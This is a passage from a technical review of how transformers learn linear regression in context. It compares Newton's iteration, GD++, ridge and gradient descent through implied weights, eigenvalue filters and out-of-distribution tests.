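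The distinction between the two classes is also slight for this problem. On a squared-error loss, BFGS is known to produce exactly the same iterates as conjugate gradient if its initial Hessian approximation is the identity matrix and every step has the optimal length.

### A construction for Newton's iteration

Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers and a hidden size of order d can carry out k rounds of Newton's iteration. Three layers set up the starting matrix, each round takes one layer, and five layers produce the prediction. Unlike the Sherman–Morrison construction, this one stores only the product Mxⱼ next to each input xⱼ, not a whole matrix. For an input x, attention computes

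Σ (Mxⱼ)(Mxⱼ·x) = MSMx

The layer subtracts half of this from Mx and doubles the result, which gives (2M − MSM)x, the next round of Newton's iteration. In the small example with input (3, 4) and label 10, suppose the stored vector is (0.03, 0.04). One layer changes it to (0.0525, 0.07), and multiplying by the label gives the weights (0.525, 0.7).

Unlike the trained network, the Newton layers use ReLU attention and let every position attend to the whole context. The proof also needs a small repair. As written, the outputs of the two attention heads sum to the absolute value of each inner product, and reversing the sign of one head's output gives the inner product itself.

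The trained network cannot be following this construction. Its 12 layers would fit only four rounds, but its errors match those expected after about 20. The construction also doesn't use the labels until the last five layers, so a readout at an earlier layer could not predict them, but the trained network's predictions improve from layer 3 on.

### Gradient descent with second-order rates

GD++, the variant of gradient descent from linear transformers, explains this early improvement better because each of its layers updates both the prediction and the inputs. It also converges fast enough, at a second-order rate that Vladymyrov and colleagues proved after the first version of the work on Newton's method appeared.

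The proof tracks the condition number κ of S as each layer turns the eigenvalues s of S into s(1 − γs)². If γ = 1/(3s_max), where s_max is the largest eigenvalue, that eigenvalue shrinks to 4/9 of its size while very small ones hardly change, so a large κ falls by a factor of about 9/4 per layer. Once κ is 1 + ε for some small ε, the next layer reduces it to about 1 + ¾ε². A single gradient step on the transformed inputs then nearly solves the problem.

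This account also comes close to the observed three Newton rounds per layer. With the starting point Fu and colleagues use, Newton's iteration initially closes only about 1/κ² of the gap along the weakest direction, and each round roughly doubles that share. It therefore needs about 2·log₂κ rounds to close most of the gap, or about 13 when κ is 100. GD++ needs about 6 layers to bring κ from 100 to near 1, so each layer is equivalent to a little over two Newton rounds.

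Vladymyrov and colleagues also trained linear networks of different depths, restricted to the form of GD++, on 20 noiseless examples in 10 dimensions. With one to five layers, the errors were 1.8, 0.34, 0.019, 0.0001 and 0.0000001. Each added layer reduced the error by a larger factor than the previous one, from 5 for the second layer to about 870 for the fifth. Plain gradient descent with a fixed step size would eventually reduce the error by a constant factor per step.

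In a footnote, Fu and colleagues cite the theorem as support for their own claim, because GD++ implicitly approximates the inverse of S. The remaining disagreement is partly about what to call the algorithm. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, found the same update in linear transformers trained to fill in a hidden block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. They consider the update closer to Newton's iteration than to gradient descent. They also object that gradient descent requires a weight vector to optimise, whereas their network only transforms data and is never given a weight vector as a training target.

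Lutz and colleagues read the algorithm directly from the parameters, without readouts. They reduced eight attention heads to one per layer with little loss of accuracy, grouped similar parameter values and dropped the small ones. The remaining parameter matrices were almost diagonal, and only three numbers varied between layers. The resulting algorithm reproduced the network's activations at every layer, with a mean squared difference below 0.0006. This is stronger evidence of how the network computes its predictions than a match between predictions, but it covers only linear attention.

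### What a retrained readout can decode

A retrained readout finds the best linear prediction available from a layer's activations, which the network itself may never compute. Suppose a network takes one gradient step per layer, starting from zero weights, and its activations keep the predictions from earlier steps. Each step closes half the remaining gap to the OLS solution along one direction and a quarter along another. The weights behind the first prediction are then 0.5 and 0.25 of the OLS weights along the two directions, and those behind the second are 0.75 and 0.4375. A readout that computes 8 times the second prediction minus 10 times the first recovers the OLS solution exactly. The implied weights at layer 2 would therefore be those of OLS, although the network was only running gradient descent.

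A real readout could not do this for every context, because its coefficients are fixed while the eigenvalues of S vary. The effect is also too small to explain the later layers. For each context, conjugate gradient picks the combination of gradient steps that fits the examples best. A network with one gradient step per layer would have taken only 7 steps by layer 7, but layer 7 matches at least 12 steps of conjugate gradient. Layers 3 to 5 match 1, 2 and 4 steps, so the readout could explain the apparent speed in those layers.

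The readout may also pick up information that later layers ignore. A researcher could check this by altering the decoded quantity in the activations and seeing whether the final prediction changes to match. Fu and colleagues report no such intervention, but their LSTM is a partial control because retraining readouts produced no progress across its layers.

A readout can also miss information. The first two layers have no measurable implied weights, but they may be copying labels next to their inputs, as the first layer of von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer network apparently did.

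In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network for each depth instead of retraining readouts. But a four-layer network learns to complete its prediction in four layers, so its output may not resemble that of the fourth layer in a deeper network.

They compared these networks with faster variants of Newton's iteration, which raise the remaining gap to the third or a higher power in each round instead of squaring it. Three ordinary rounds raise the gap to the eighth power, as does one round of the eighth-order variant, so "three rounds per layer" and "one eighth-order round per layer" describe the same weights.

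### Replications and disputes since 2025

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) partly reproduced the fast convergence in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*. They trained softmax transformers with up to 64 layers on 20 examples in five dimensions. At first, accuracy improved faster with depth than gradient descent improves with steps, as Fu and colleagues had found. But going from 32 to 64 layers made little difference. The lowest mean squared error was around 10⁻⁸, while gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller.

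Liu and colleagues conclude that these transformers do not learn standard numerical algorithms. They trace this to difficulty with multiplication, which both gradient descent and Newton's iteration require. Even an eight-layer transformer trained only to multiply pairs of numbers had an error of 10⁻⁶. They also prove that one single-head softmax attention layer cannot square its inputs exactly.

Fu and colleagues had also seen progress slow in the last layers, but suggested that training does little to reduce the error further once it is small. Both explanations have some support. Linear attention and a related architecture can represent precise gradient descent, but Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training left these networks far less precise than they could be.

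The stall weakens the claim about convergence rates, because the log log(1/ε) rate describes how quickly a method reaches very small errors. The linear trend from layer 3 to layer 9 comes largely from the earlier phase, when Newton's iteration is still reaching the weak directions.

*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) is a recent first-order account. It argues that K attention layers can approximate K gradient steps when the context is very long. The argument uses attention matrices chosen for this purpose, so it doesn't show whether training produces a transformer that works this way.

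Trained networks don't always iterate. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, small networks trained to output the least-squares estimate mainly used layer normalisation to do the division in the OLS formula, although one run may have been an exception. The task had one input coordinate, so inverting S only required dividing by a number, and the networks may have had too few layers for a useful number of gradient steps.

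*Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) studies transformers that output a series of weight estimates before giving a final one. After two-stage training, the estimates approximate those of the heavy-ball method, which adds part of the previous step to each new gradient step. When well tuned, this first-order method needs on the order of √κ·log(1/ε) steps. Because the network outputs every estimate, researchers can compare the steps without retraining a readout.

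## Why one weight vector fits many algorithms

The argument from implied weights to an algorithm has three premises and a conclusion:

1. With the context fixed, the network's predictions are linear in the query.
2. The implied weights match those of algorithm A.
3. No other plausible algorithm gives these weights.
4. Therefore, the network runs A.

Researchers can check whether the model's predictions are linear by measuring residuals on fresh test inputs, and low loss on linear tasks guarantees approximate linearity. Cosines and distances measure how closely the implied weights match those of algorithm A. It is much harder to show that no other algorithm fits equally well, because that claim also covers algorithms nobody has tried. A short proof shows that the claim is false for the algorithms researchers compare most often.

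### Eigenvalue filters

OLS, ridge and gradient descent all compute their weights from S and Xᵀy, and they treat each eigenvector of S separately. Take an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, and let b be the component of Xᵀy along it. OLS gives the weights the component b/s, and ridge gives b/(s + λ). Gradient descent starts at zero, and each step multiplies the remaining distance from b/s by 1 − ηs. (Here η absorbs the factor 1/n.) Each method therefore multiplies b by a number that depends on s, called a filter:

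| Method | Filter |
|---|---|
| OLS | 1/s |
| Ridge | 1/(s + λ) |
| t gradient steps | (1 − (1 − ηs)ᵗ)/s |

If all the eigenvalues are equal, a filter multiplies Xᵀy by one number. Every method then returns weights in the same direction, and a suitable penalty or step size can make their lengths equal too. For example, if every eigenvalue is 4, ridge with λ = 4 and one gradient step with η = 0.125 both return Xᵀy/8.

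Long contexts come close to this case when the inputs are standard Gaussian, because S/n approaches the identity matrix as the number of examples grows. A context with a single example has the same effect, because S then has only one non-zero eigenvalue.

### Newton's iteration as gradient descent

Unequal eigenvalues do not always help tell algorithms apart. If Newton's iteration starts from M₀ = ηI, k rounds give exactly the same weights as 2ᵏ gradient steps with step size η, for any context.

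To prove this, write Nₜ for the matrix by which t gradient steps multiply Xᵀy. Each step replaces w with (I − ηS)w + ηXᵀy, so starting from zero gives

Nₜ = η[I + (I − ηS) + … + (I − ηS)ᵗ⁻¹]

Multiplying by S makes the sum telescope, which leaves NₜS = I − (I − ηS)ᵗ. The sum for 2t steps consists of the first t terms and the same t terms multiplied by (I − ηS)ᵗ. Therefore

N₂ₜ = Nₜ + (I − ηS)ᵗNₜ = Nₜ + (I − NₜS)Nₜ = 2Nₜ − NₜSNₜ

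The right-hand side is Newton's update. One gradient step has N₁ = ηI, which is also Newton's starting matrix, so the first Newton round gives N₂, the second gives N₄, and round k gives the matrix for 2ᵏ gradient steps. The proof doesn't require inverting S, so it also covers contexts with fewer examples than dimensions.

With s = 0.5, η = 1 and Xᵀy = 1, gradient descent produces 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 in its first four steps. Newton's method starts at 1, moves to 2·1 − 0.5·1² = 1.5 in the first round, and reaches 2·1.5 − 0.5·1.5² = 1.875 in the second. Both approach the OLS value of 2.

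Numerical analysts have long used this relation. *Convergence Rate Improvement of Richardson and Newton-Schulz Iterations* (2020) treats Newton's iteration as a fast way to expand a matrix power series. Richardson iteration, which for this problem is gradient descent with a fixed step size, adds up the same series term by term. *Systematic Review of Newton-Schulz Iterations with Unified Factorizations* (2022) gives the error after k rounds of Newton's iteration as the starting error raised to the power 2ᵏ.

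When Newton's method starts from ηI, ten rounds produce the same weights as 1,024 gradient steps, so weights that match one also match the other. Telling the two algorithms apart requires evidence about how the network reaches the weights, because more contexts, more queries or a better similarity measure cannot separate them.

### The starting point αS

Fu and colleagues start Newton's iteration from αS instead of ηI. *SOFT* (2021), a paper on a softmax-free transformer, uses the same kind of start for a different matrix and proves that the iteration converges to the pseudo-inverse if α is small enough. Starting from ηI would not give the pseudo-inverse of a singular S, because M would double each round along directions orthogonal to the context's inputs. The weights would still be correct, since Xᵀy has no component in those directions.

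The same proof works for this start after a small change. If every gradient is premultiplied by S, the update becomes

w ← w − αS(Sw − Xᵀy)

and its first step from zero gives αSXᵀy. Replacing (I − ηS) with (I − αS²) in the sum above, and multiplying each term by αS instead of η, again turns doubling the number of steps into one Newton round. So k rounds from αS equal 2ᵏ of these premultiplied steps. With s = 0.5, α = 1 and Xᵀy = 1, the steps give 0.5, 0.875, 1.156 and 1.367, and Newton gives 0.5, 0.875 and 1.367.

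The filter is now (1 − (1 − αs²)^(2ᵏ))/s, which plain gradient descent does not produce at any number of steps. The premultiplied version recovers weak directions more slowly because each step closes a fraction αs² of the gap instead of ηs. We can detect this difference from the implied weights, but it comes from the factor S, which a first-order method can include as easily as Newton's iteration can.

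Fu and colleagues also compare the powers of S that each method reaches. After k rounds, Newton's weights involve powers of S up to 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1, whereas the highest power in k gradient steps grows only in proportion to k. They call this an exponential separation. Yet 2ᵏ premultiplied gradient steps reach exactly the same power as k Newton rounds, so the two methods compute the same function and differ in how much each step achieves.

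### Ridge and early stopping

Ridge regression is close enough to early-stopped gradient descent to be a serious alternative explanation. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares ridge with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for infinitely small steps. Along each eigenvector, gradient flow recovers a share 1 − e⁻ˣ of the OLS component, where x = ηts, while ridge with λ = 1/(ηt) recovers x/(1 + x).

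Ali and colleagues use two inequalities that together show that the gradient-flow share is between 1 and 1.2985 times the ridge share for every x. Kantorovich's inequality, a standard bound for vectors whose components differ by limited factors, then implies that the two weight vectors have a cosine of at least 0.991 on every context. Separating the methods by cosine similarity alone would require resolving differences smaller than 0.01.

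Their main theorem shows that the expected squared distance of gradient flow's weights from the true weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, at any stopping time. If both methods use their best settings, the ratio is at most 1.22 on average over true weights with no preferred direction. In a simulation with 500 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the ratio never exceeded 1.22 with the penalty set by the formula above. It stayed below 1.006 when they instead compared estimates of equal length.

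Gradient descent with finite steps is also exactly a ridge estimate if the penalty may differ between directions. Ali and colleagues derive the penalty, which in the present notation is

q(s) = s(1 − ηs)ᵗ/(1 − (1 − ηs)ᵗ)

For s = 0.5, η = 1 and t = 4, the penalty is 1/30, and 1/(0.5 + 1/30) is again 1.875. With a similar penalty, the gradient flow solution equals the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior. But that prior depends on the context's inputs, so early stopping is not equivalent to Bayesian inference with one fixed prior.

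The table compares the methods on a context whose eigenvalues are 1, 0.5 and 0.1 and whose OLS weights have a component of 1 along each eigenvector. The ridge penalty is λ = 1/(ηt).

| Method | s = 1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.1 | Cosine with four gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four gradient steps, η = 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Two Newton rounds from 0.5I | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.999 |
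| Two Newton rounds from 0.5S | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| OLS | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |

The ridge and gradient descent weight vectors point in almost the same direction, even though the largest eigenvalue is ten times the smallest. Their lengths differ more, at 0.85 and 1.17.

### Evidence that can separate the candidates

A researcher can estimate the network's filter directly instead of comparing whole weight vectors. For each context, they can divide the implied weights' component along each eigenvector by the OLS weights' component and plot the ratio against the eigenvalue. If a method sets its step size from the largest eigenvalue, as Newton's iteration does here, the horizontal axis should show each eigenvalue divided by the largest one.

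The ends of the curve are the most informative. When the eigenvalue s is small, halving it halves the share that ridge and plain gradient descent recover, but quarters the share that Newton's iteration started from αS recovers. When s is large, doubling it roughly halves the share that ridge leaves unrecovered, but squares that share for gradient descent with small steps. An unrecovered share of 0.1 would fall to about 0.05 under ridge and 0.01 under gradient descent.

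This test needs contexts with widely spread eigenvalues. For standard Gaussian inputs, the best contexts have about as many examples as dimensions. With 20 examples in 20 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue is typically thousands of times the smallest. Shorter contexts help too, because accurate methods can still give different results on them.

Conjugate gradient needs a different test because its filter depends on the labels as well as on S. The test uses one set of inputs with two label vectors, y and y′, from independent tasks. If the filter depends only on S, the implied weights are linear in the labels, so the labels (y + y′)/√2 must give the weights (ŵ + ŵ′)/√2. Conjugate gradient stopped early generally fails this test, as does the posterior mean for a finite list of tasks. With Gaussian tasks, the combined labels also come from the training distribution, so a failure would not simply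 be due to unfamiliar data.

Conjugate gradient is worth the effort because a transformer can run it with little computation. *NLAFormer* (2025) proves that, after one layer of preparation, a single layer with two attention heads can carry out one iteration, though training is not guaranteed to find this solution.

When two methods have the same filter, progress across layers is the main evidence for distinguishing them. A 12-layer network can't perform 1,024 gradient steps at one step per layer. Fu and colleagues support this point with known lower bounds, which show that every gradient-based method needs on the order of log(1/ε) steps to come within ε of the solution for smooth, strongly convex problems. They add that a fixed preconditioner doesn't give gradient descent a second-order rate.

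However, the bounds are on the number of steps, so a conclusion about layers requires an assumption about how much one layer can do. A plain gradient step raises the highest power of S by one. A layer of GD++ also changes the inputs, which can triple the highest power. Limited depth therefore rules out plain gradient descent with one or a few steps per layer, but not every method that could be called gradient descent.

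Lutz and colleagues show how thin the line between the names can be. If the input matrix A is rescaled to have a largest singular value of 1 at every layer, and the constants have suitable values, the input change in GD++ becomes

A ← ½(3I − AAᵀ)A

which is a standard Newton–Schulz iteration. Earlier work described the same change as preconditioning for gradient descent. Since both descriptions specify the same arithmetic, no measurement of the network can decide between them.

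Limits on width also rule out some methods. Fu and colleagues found that one-head networks with a hidden size of 32 or 64 can imitate OLS in 20 dimensions, while smaller ones fail. Like the earlier results on width, this counts against the Sherman–Morrison construction, unless the network spreads the construction's matrix over many positions.

### Free step counts and missing baselines

Most comparisons fit the number of steps separately for each candidate algorithm, which makes a wrong candidate look better. Suppose a network runs two Newton rounds from 0.5S on the context in the table. The weights from four steps of plain gradient descent have a cosine of 0.97 with the network's implied weights, but those from one step have a cosine of 0.996. A researcher who picked the number of steps by cosine would report a near-perfect match with a single gradient step, even though its weight vector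 is about half as long as the network's. Picking by distance would give two steps.

Collecting more contexts would not solve this problem. Fitting one step count to many contexts makes a chance match unlikely, but several families of methods may each contain a member close to the network. A fairer comparison would choose the step count on some context lengths, test it on others, and give every family the same freedom. It would also include ridge regression with a penalty that shrinks from layer to layer, since Fu and colleagues' main layer comparison covers only gradient descent and Newton's iteration.

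Averaging over context lengths raises the scores further. In 20 dimensions without noise, 20 examples determine the task, so any two accurate predictors have a cosine near 1 at 21 of the 40 lengths. Whether a score is high also depends on what an unrelated network would get. Even the errors of the LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained have a similarity of 0.920 with those of Newton's iteration, compared with 0.991 for the transformer's errors.

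Research on language models shows how much a missing baseline can matter. Damai Dai and colleagues had reported that examples in the prompt change a language model's activations in much the same way as fine-tuning on those examples, which updates the model's parameters by gradient descent. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the same kind of model, with 1.3 billion parameters, and added untrained models as a baseline.

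They first found a flaw in one of the measures. This measure is the cosine between the change that the prompt causes in z, the attention output with no examples, and the change that fine-tuning causes in it. The original version rescaled every output to length 1 before subtracting. Suppose the two changes are unrelated vectors r and r′, at right angles to each other and to z, each with three times the squared length of z. After rescaling, the changes point along r − z and r′ − z. Both contain −z, so their cosine is 0.25 instead of the correct 0.

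With the rescaling removed, the average similarity in attention outputs over five datasets was 0.086 for the trained model and 0.088 for the untrained one. An untrained model cannot learn in context, so this similarity is not evidence of a learned algorithm. A second measure, based on changes in attention scores, still gives some evidence, because the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15.

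Deutch and colleagues also point out that each layer in a forward pass can use only information from earlier layers, whereas fine-tuning updates a layer with gradients from later ones. When they replaced ordinary fine-tuning with a version that trains each layer on its own prediction, the average similarities over six datasets rose from 0.10 to 0.17 and from 0.27 to 0.34. Both remain low, and the researchers note that side effects such as larger updates might explain the improvement.

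These results concern gradient descent on all the parameters of a language model. In the regression experiments, the supposed gradient descent acts on a d-dimensional weight vector, and Deutch and colleagues treat the two claims as separate. The untrained control can still be used in the regression setting. A researcher could retrain readouts on every layer of an untrained regression transformer and report how closely its implied weights match each method.

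### Pretrained language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two hypotheses. The first is that some transformer parameters make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. The second is that ordinary language-model training produces such parameters. Constructions and networks trained only on regression support the first hypothesis, but Shen and colleagues argue that they give little support to the second.

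One of their arguments uses the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch sums the examples' gradients, so their order makes no difference. The researchers gave the language model LLaMa-7B eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more with the order than they did when it was fine-tuned on the same examples, even with optimisers that process examples in sequence.

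The argument is valid, but sensitivity to order counts equally against OLS, ridge and Newton's iteration, because they also depend on the examples only through the sums S and Xᵀy. It also rules out only an exact match, since a network that approximates an order-independent method may still make errors that depend on order. A simple check for regression networks is to shuffle the context and measure how much the implied weights change. If they change by as much as the weights of two candidate methods differ, the data cannot support a choice between those methods.

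Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMa-7B on one to eight examples, updating either the whole model or one matrix in a single layer, and compared its ten most probable next tokens with those from in-context learning. The overlap was consistently smaller than between two in-context runs with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight news examples gave 42 per cent accuracy, and it took hundreds of examples to approach the accuracy that in-context learning reached with a few.

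This is good evidence against equating in-context learning with fine-tuning the whole model. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent on some small model inside the network, since Shen and colleagues could test only a few guesses about where such a model might be. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis.

### What a match with an estimator establishes

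A defender of implied weights can drop the claim that A is the only algorithm that fits, and conclude only that the network computes approximately the same estimator as A on the contexts tested. Akyürek and colleagues come close to this position. They place their comparisons at the computational level, the neuroscientist David Marr's term for an account of what a system computes rather than the steps it uses.

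The disagreement is also partly about the word "algorithm". Akyürek and colleagues define a learning algorithm as an estimator, a map from a set of examples to a predictor. Under that definition, two Newton rounds and four gradient steps from the same start are the same algorithm, and an exact match on every context would identify it.

The weaker conclusion can still be tested. If a network computes a filter g, raising the label of example i by δ must change the network's implied weights by δ·g(S)xᵢ. For the single example (3, 4), changing the label from 10 to 15 should move the weights from (1.2, 1.6) to (1.8, 2.4) under OLS, and from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.9, 1.2) under ridge with λ = 25. A researcher can therefore predict how the network will respond to a mislabelled example without knowing the steps of its computation. The match also rules out alternatives such as averaging the labels of the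 nearest inputs.

But the defence does not cover another hypothesis from Akyürek and colleagues, that the network encodes a small model in its activations and trains it there. Lutz and colleagues illustrate why matching weights cannot support this hypothesis. They extracted one algorithm from a network that predicts missing data and never stores a weight vector. They extracted a related algorithm from a modified network that is trained to output the weights and updates an estimate of them at every layer. The two algorithms give identical predictions at every step, so their implied weights are also identical.

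Even the claim about the estimator is supported only for the contexts used to test it. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) therefore tests networks on inputs from directions absent in training.

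## Tests outside the training distribution

Given enough noiseless examples, OLS finds the true weights whatever distribution the inputs come from, so a network that runs OLS should too. Hill and colleagues tested this with the 12-layer design of Garg and colleagues, again with 20 dimensions and up to 40 noiseless examples. The main change was that they drew all training inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace. They then tested the network on inputs from that subspace, from its orthogonal complement (the ten directions at right angles to it) and from the full space.

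### Training on half of the input space

In the training subspace, the network predicted about as well as OLS while the context was too short to determine the task. With longer contexts, the error of OLS was several orders of magnitude lower than the network's. The network did much worse on the complement and the full space, whereas OLS needs only 10 examples to solve the complement and 20 to solve the full space. Training for up to three times as long made no appreciable difference.

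Hill and colleagues also blended the two kinds of input, multiplying the part of each input inside the training subspace by t and the part outside it by 1 − t. The error rose gradually as t fell from 1 to 0, so the network has no sharp boundary beyond which it fails.

The network is not simply running OLS on the part of each input that lies in the training subspace, which would be the simplest way to keep the OLS account. Hill and colleagues tested this by projecting the inputs onto that subspace and running OLS with the original labels. In the blending experiment, the network's errors differed from those of this baseline. The baseline makes large errors too, because the discarded part of each input still affects the label and acts as noise. For full-space inputs, the noise has a variance of about 10, so with 40 examples the expected squared error is about 10·(1 + 10/29), or 13.4, compared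 with 20 for always predicting zero.

The update rule for plain gradient descent suggests why. An input x changes the first layer's matrix by a column vector times xᵀ, which leaves the layer's response to any direction orthogonal to x unchanged. If all the training inputs lie in one subspace, the response to directions orthogonal to that subspace stays at its random starting value. Unfamiliar directions therefore produce arbitrary activations instead of disappearing. This is only approximately true here, because the labels pass through the same layer and the optimiser, AdamW, rescales each parameter's update separately.

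The activations just before the readout also differ between inputs from the training subspace and inputs from its complement. For inputs from the training subspace, they vary mainly along two directions that are nearly the same in every prompt. Hill and colleagues call this pattern a spectral signature. A statistical test based on these directions accepted 94 per cent of prompts from the training subspace and 19 per cent from the complement. For a network trained on the full space, it accepted over 90 per cent of both. Researchers can use the signature to detect unfamiliar prompts, but it does not identify the algorithm that the network runs on familiar ones.

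### Components that the test inputs leave undetermined

Suppose a researcher extracts implied weights from this network using test inputs like those in training. These inputs all lie in a 10-dimensional subspace, so X′ᵀX′ has no inverse, and the predictions determine only ten of the twenty components of ŵ. The pseudo-inverse sets the other ten to zero regardless of what the network has learned.

Suppose that every training input in two dimensions is a multiple of (1, 0), and that the network predicts 2u for the query (u, 0). The weights (2, 0), (2, 5) and (2, −100) all reproduce its predictions. The pseudo-inverse returns (2, 0), as does OLS on a context from the same line. These two weight vectors have a cosine of 1 and a distance of 0, and the fit explains all of the variance. For the query (1, 1), OLS predicts 2, but the network could predict any value.

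Test inputs from the full space would determine every component of the implied weights, which more queries from the same line could not do. However, these inputs would measure how the network responds to unfamiliar queries after a familiar context. A context from the complement has its own implied weights, which need a separate fit. A report of implied weights should therefore state where the context and the test inputs came from, and compare weights only along directions that the test inputs cover. Even along those directions, a non-linear network's implied weights can change with the scale of the test inputs.

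### Restricting the tasks instead of the inputs

Hill and colleagues ran a second version in which the inputs covered the full space but the training tasks' weight vectors came from a 10-dimensional subspace. The network failed in almost the same way on tasks from the complement. In this version every component of the implied weights is determined, and their average length was 0.35 inside the training subspace and 0.04 outside it. The ratio is consistent with the network having learned which subspace the training tasks came from. The lengths are puzzling, though, because accurate implied weights for tasks from the training distribution would have an average length of about 3.1, as the tasks' own weight vectors do.

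This failure is weaker evidence against a regression algorithm, because OLS is not the best estimator for these training tasks. If all the weight vectors lie in a known subspace, the posterior mean for noiseless labels is OLS on the projected inputs, which needs 10 examples instead of 20. A network that had learned this estimator perfectly would still fail on tasks from the complement. Hill and colleagues also trained networks on task subspaces of 5 and 15 dimensions, and the error levelled off once the number of examples reached the subspace's dimension, as it would with this estimator.

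Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated the size of this failure for one layer of linear attention in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*. If the training tasks come from an r-dimensional subspace and the test tasks from one tilted by an angle θ, the error with very long noiseless contexts is r·sin²θ. The layer projects the weights onto the training subspace and loses the component outside it. With training tasks along (1, 0), for example, it would recover the task (0.87, 0.5) as (0.87, 0), with a squared error of 0.25. A six-layer softmax transformer had the same errors once its contexts were long enough. Projection thus describes networks trained on restricted weights well, but it did not describe the one trained on restricted inputs.

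Kwon and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on tasks from either of two orthogonal subspaces. The networks then solved tasks between the two subspaces, even though these tasks had zero probability in training. The researchers suggest that in-context learning generalises to new tasks that lie in the span of the training tasks.

Other experiments show that covering the span is not always enough. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, drew ten-dimensional weight vectors of length 1 from a cap around a fixed direction v. Even a cap that reaches only 15° from v spans the whole space, but networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well only on tasks inside the cap. With larger caps, error was low and nearly equal in every direction. The threshold was about the same in three dimensions, where a 120° cap covers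 75 per cent of the sphere, as in ten, where it covers 94 per cent, so the fraction of the sphere covered does not seem to explain the success. The threshold was also the same for networks with two, three and ten layers.

The tests near −v are especially informative because reversing every label turns a task near v into one near −v, and OLS, ridge, gradient descent and Newton's iteration all reverse their weights in response. A network that ran any of these methods would be equally accurate on both tasks. The networks trained on small caps were not, so none of these methods describes them. The networks trained on large caps passed this test. Outside the cap, they were also more accurate than the posterior mean for their training tasks, which would fail there.

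Goddard and colleagues also restricted the input directions instead of the task directions. The networks again generalised once the cap was large enough, this time at about 105°, though the change was less clean.

### Precision and scale

Even on problems from the training distribution, trained transformers are far less precise than standard algorithms. *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, an earlier workshop paper by Liu, Grogan and colleagues, reports that the mean squared error levelled off at 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude above that of simple methods such as gradient descent. The deeper networks in their later paper reached a lower error, but it also levelled off.

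Hill and colleagues treat the gap in their experiment as proof that transformers do not emulate least squares even within the training distribution. The gap rules out an exact solution and an iteration run to convergence. But OLS has only rounding error on noiseless data, so any approximation will look worse by many orders of magnitude. A mean squared error of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a typical error of 0.003, and an accurate iteration stopped after a fixed number of rounds could easily leave an error that large.

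Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 20 examples in five dimensions, then multiplied the hidden weights by ten while keeping the singular values of X the same, which made every label ten times as large. OLS, ridge and gradient descent with a fixed number of steps would all return weights ten times as long, so any squared error would grow by a factor of 100. The transformer's error grew by a factor of 10⁸, so no method that is linear in the labels can describe this network at both scales.

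*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) compares transformers with OLS on contexts altered to force a chosen wrong prediction. Their predictions diverged as the chosen value became less typical of the training data, and they diverged more when the alteration targeted the transformer than when it targeted OLS. This suggests that the transformers were not running OLS, because an alteration designed against one should then mislead the other in the same way.

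### Shifts that trained networks tolerate

Garg and colleagues had more success in several tests of their network, which they had trained on standard Gaussian inputs from the full space. The table lists its errors with 40 examples, on a scale where always predicting zero normally gives an error of 1.

| Change at test time | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| All inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.00057 |
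| Query repeats an input from the context | 0.0005 |
| Context inputs share one pattern of signs, query has another | 0.004 |
| True weights doubled | 0.0016 |
| True weights tripled | 0.028 |
| All inputs halved | 0.013 |
| All inputs doubled | 0.043 |
| All inputs tripled | 0.58 |

In the second row, a network trained on the full space can handle a subspace. Hill and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, and their network, trained on a subspace, could not handle the full space. Garg and colleagues used a curriculum that included low-dimensional inputs, which might have prepared their network for subspaces, but a network trained without the curriculum was just as robust.

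Hill and colleagues suggest that the earlier tests succeeded because the shift was between the context and the query, not between training and testing. That explains the test with different sign patterns, but not the subspace test. A better explanation for both is that every direction in the test inputs had also occurred in training.

Tests with noisy labels support the OLS account more directly. Garg and colleagues added noise to the labels in the prompts of a network trained only on noiseless ones. With noisy labels, the error of OLS peaks when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions, because OLS fits the noise along directions with small eigenvalues. The network's error peaked at the same point. A table of memorised answers would not reproduce this OLS error on data unlike the training data.

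The results on ill-conditioned inputs from Fu and colleagues are sometimes counted with these successes, but they had trained that network on such inputs.

Zhang and colleagues explain, for one layer of linear attention, why some shifts do little harm and others a great deal. Suppose the training inputs have covariance Λ, the test inputs have covariance Λ′, and all contexts are long. The sum (1/M)Σyᵢxᵢ then approaches Λ′w, and the trained layer multiplies it by approximately Λ⁻¹, so the implied weights are

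ŵ ≈ Λ⁻¹Λ′w

If Λ′ = Λ, this equals w for any task, including tasks unlike those in training. The query does not appear in the formula, so its distribution can change too. Changing the context's inputs causes errors because the layer still applies the old Λ⁻¹. For example, doubling every input makes Λ′ four times Λ, so the layer returns 4w.

Training on contexts with different covariances did not fix this weakness in the linear layer. Zhang and colleagues found that large non-linear transformers performed better, especially when trained on such contexts.

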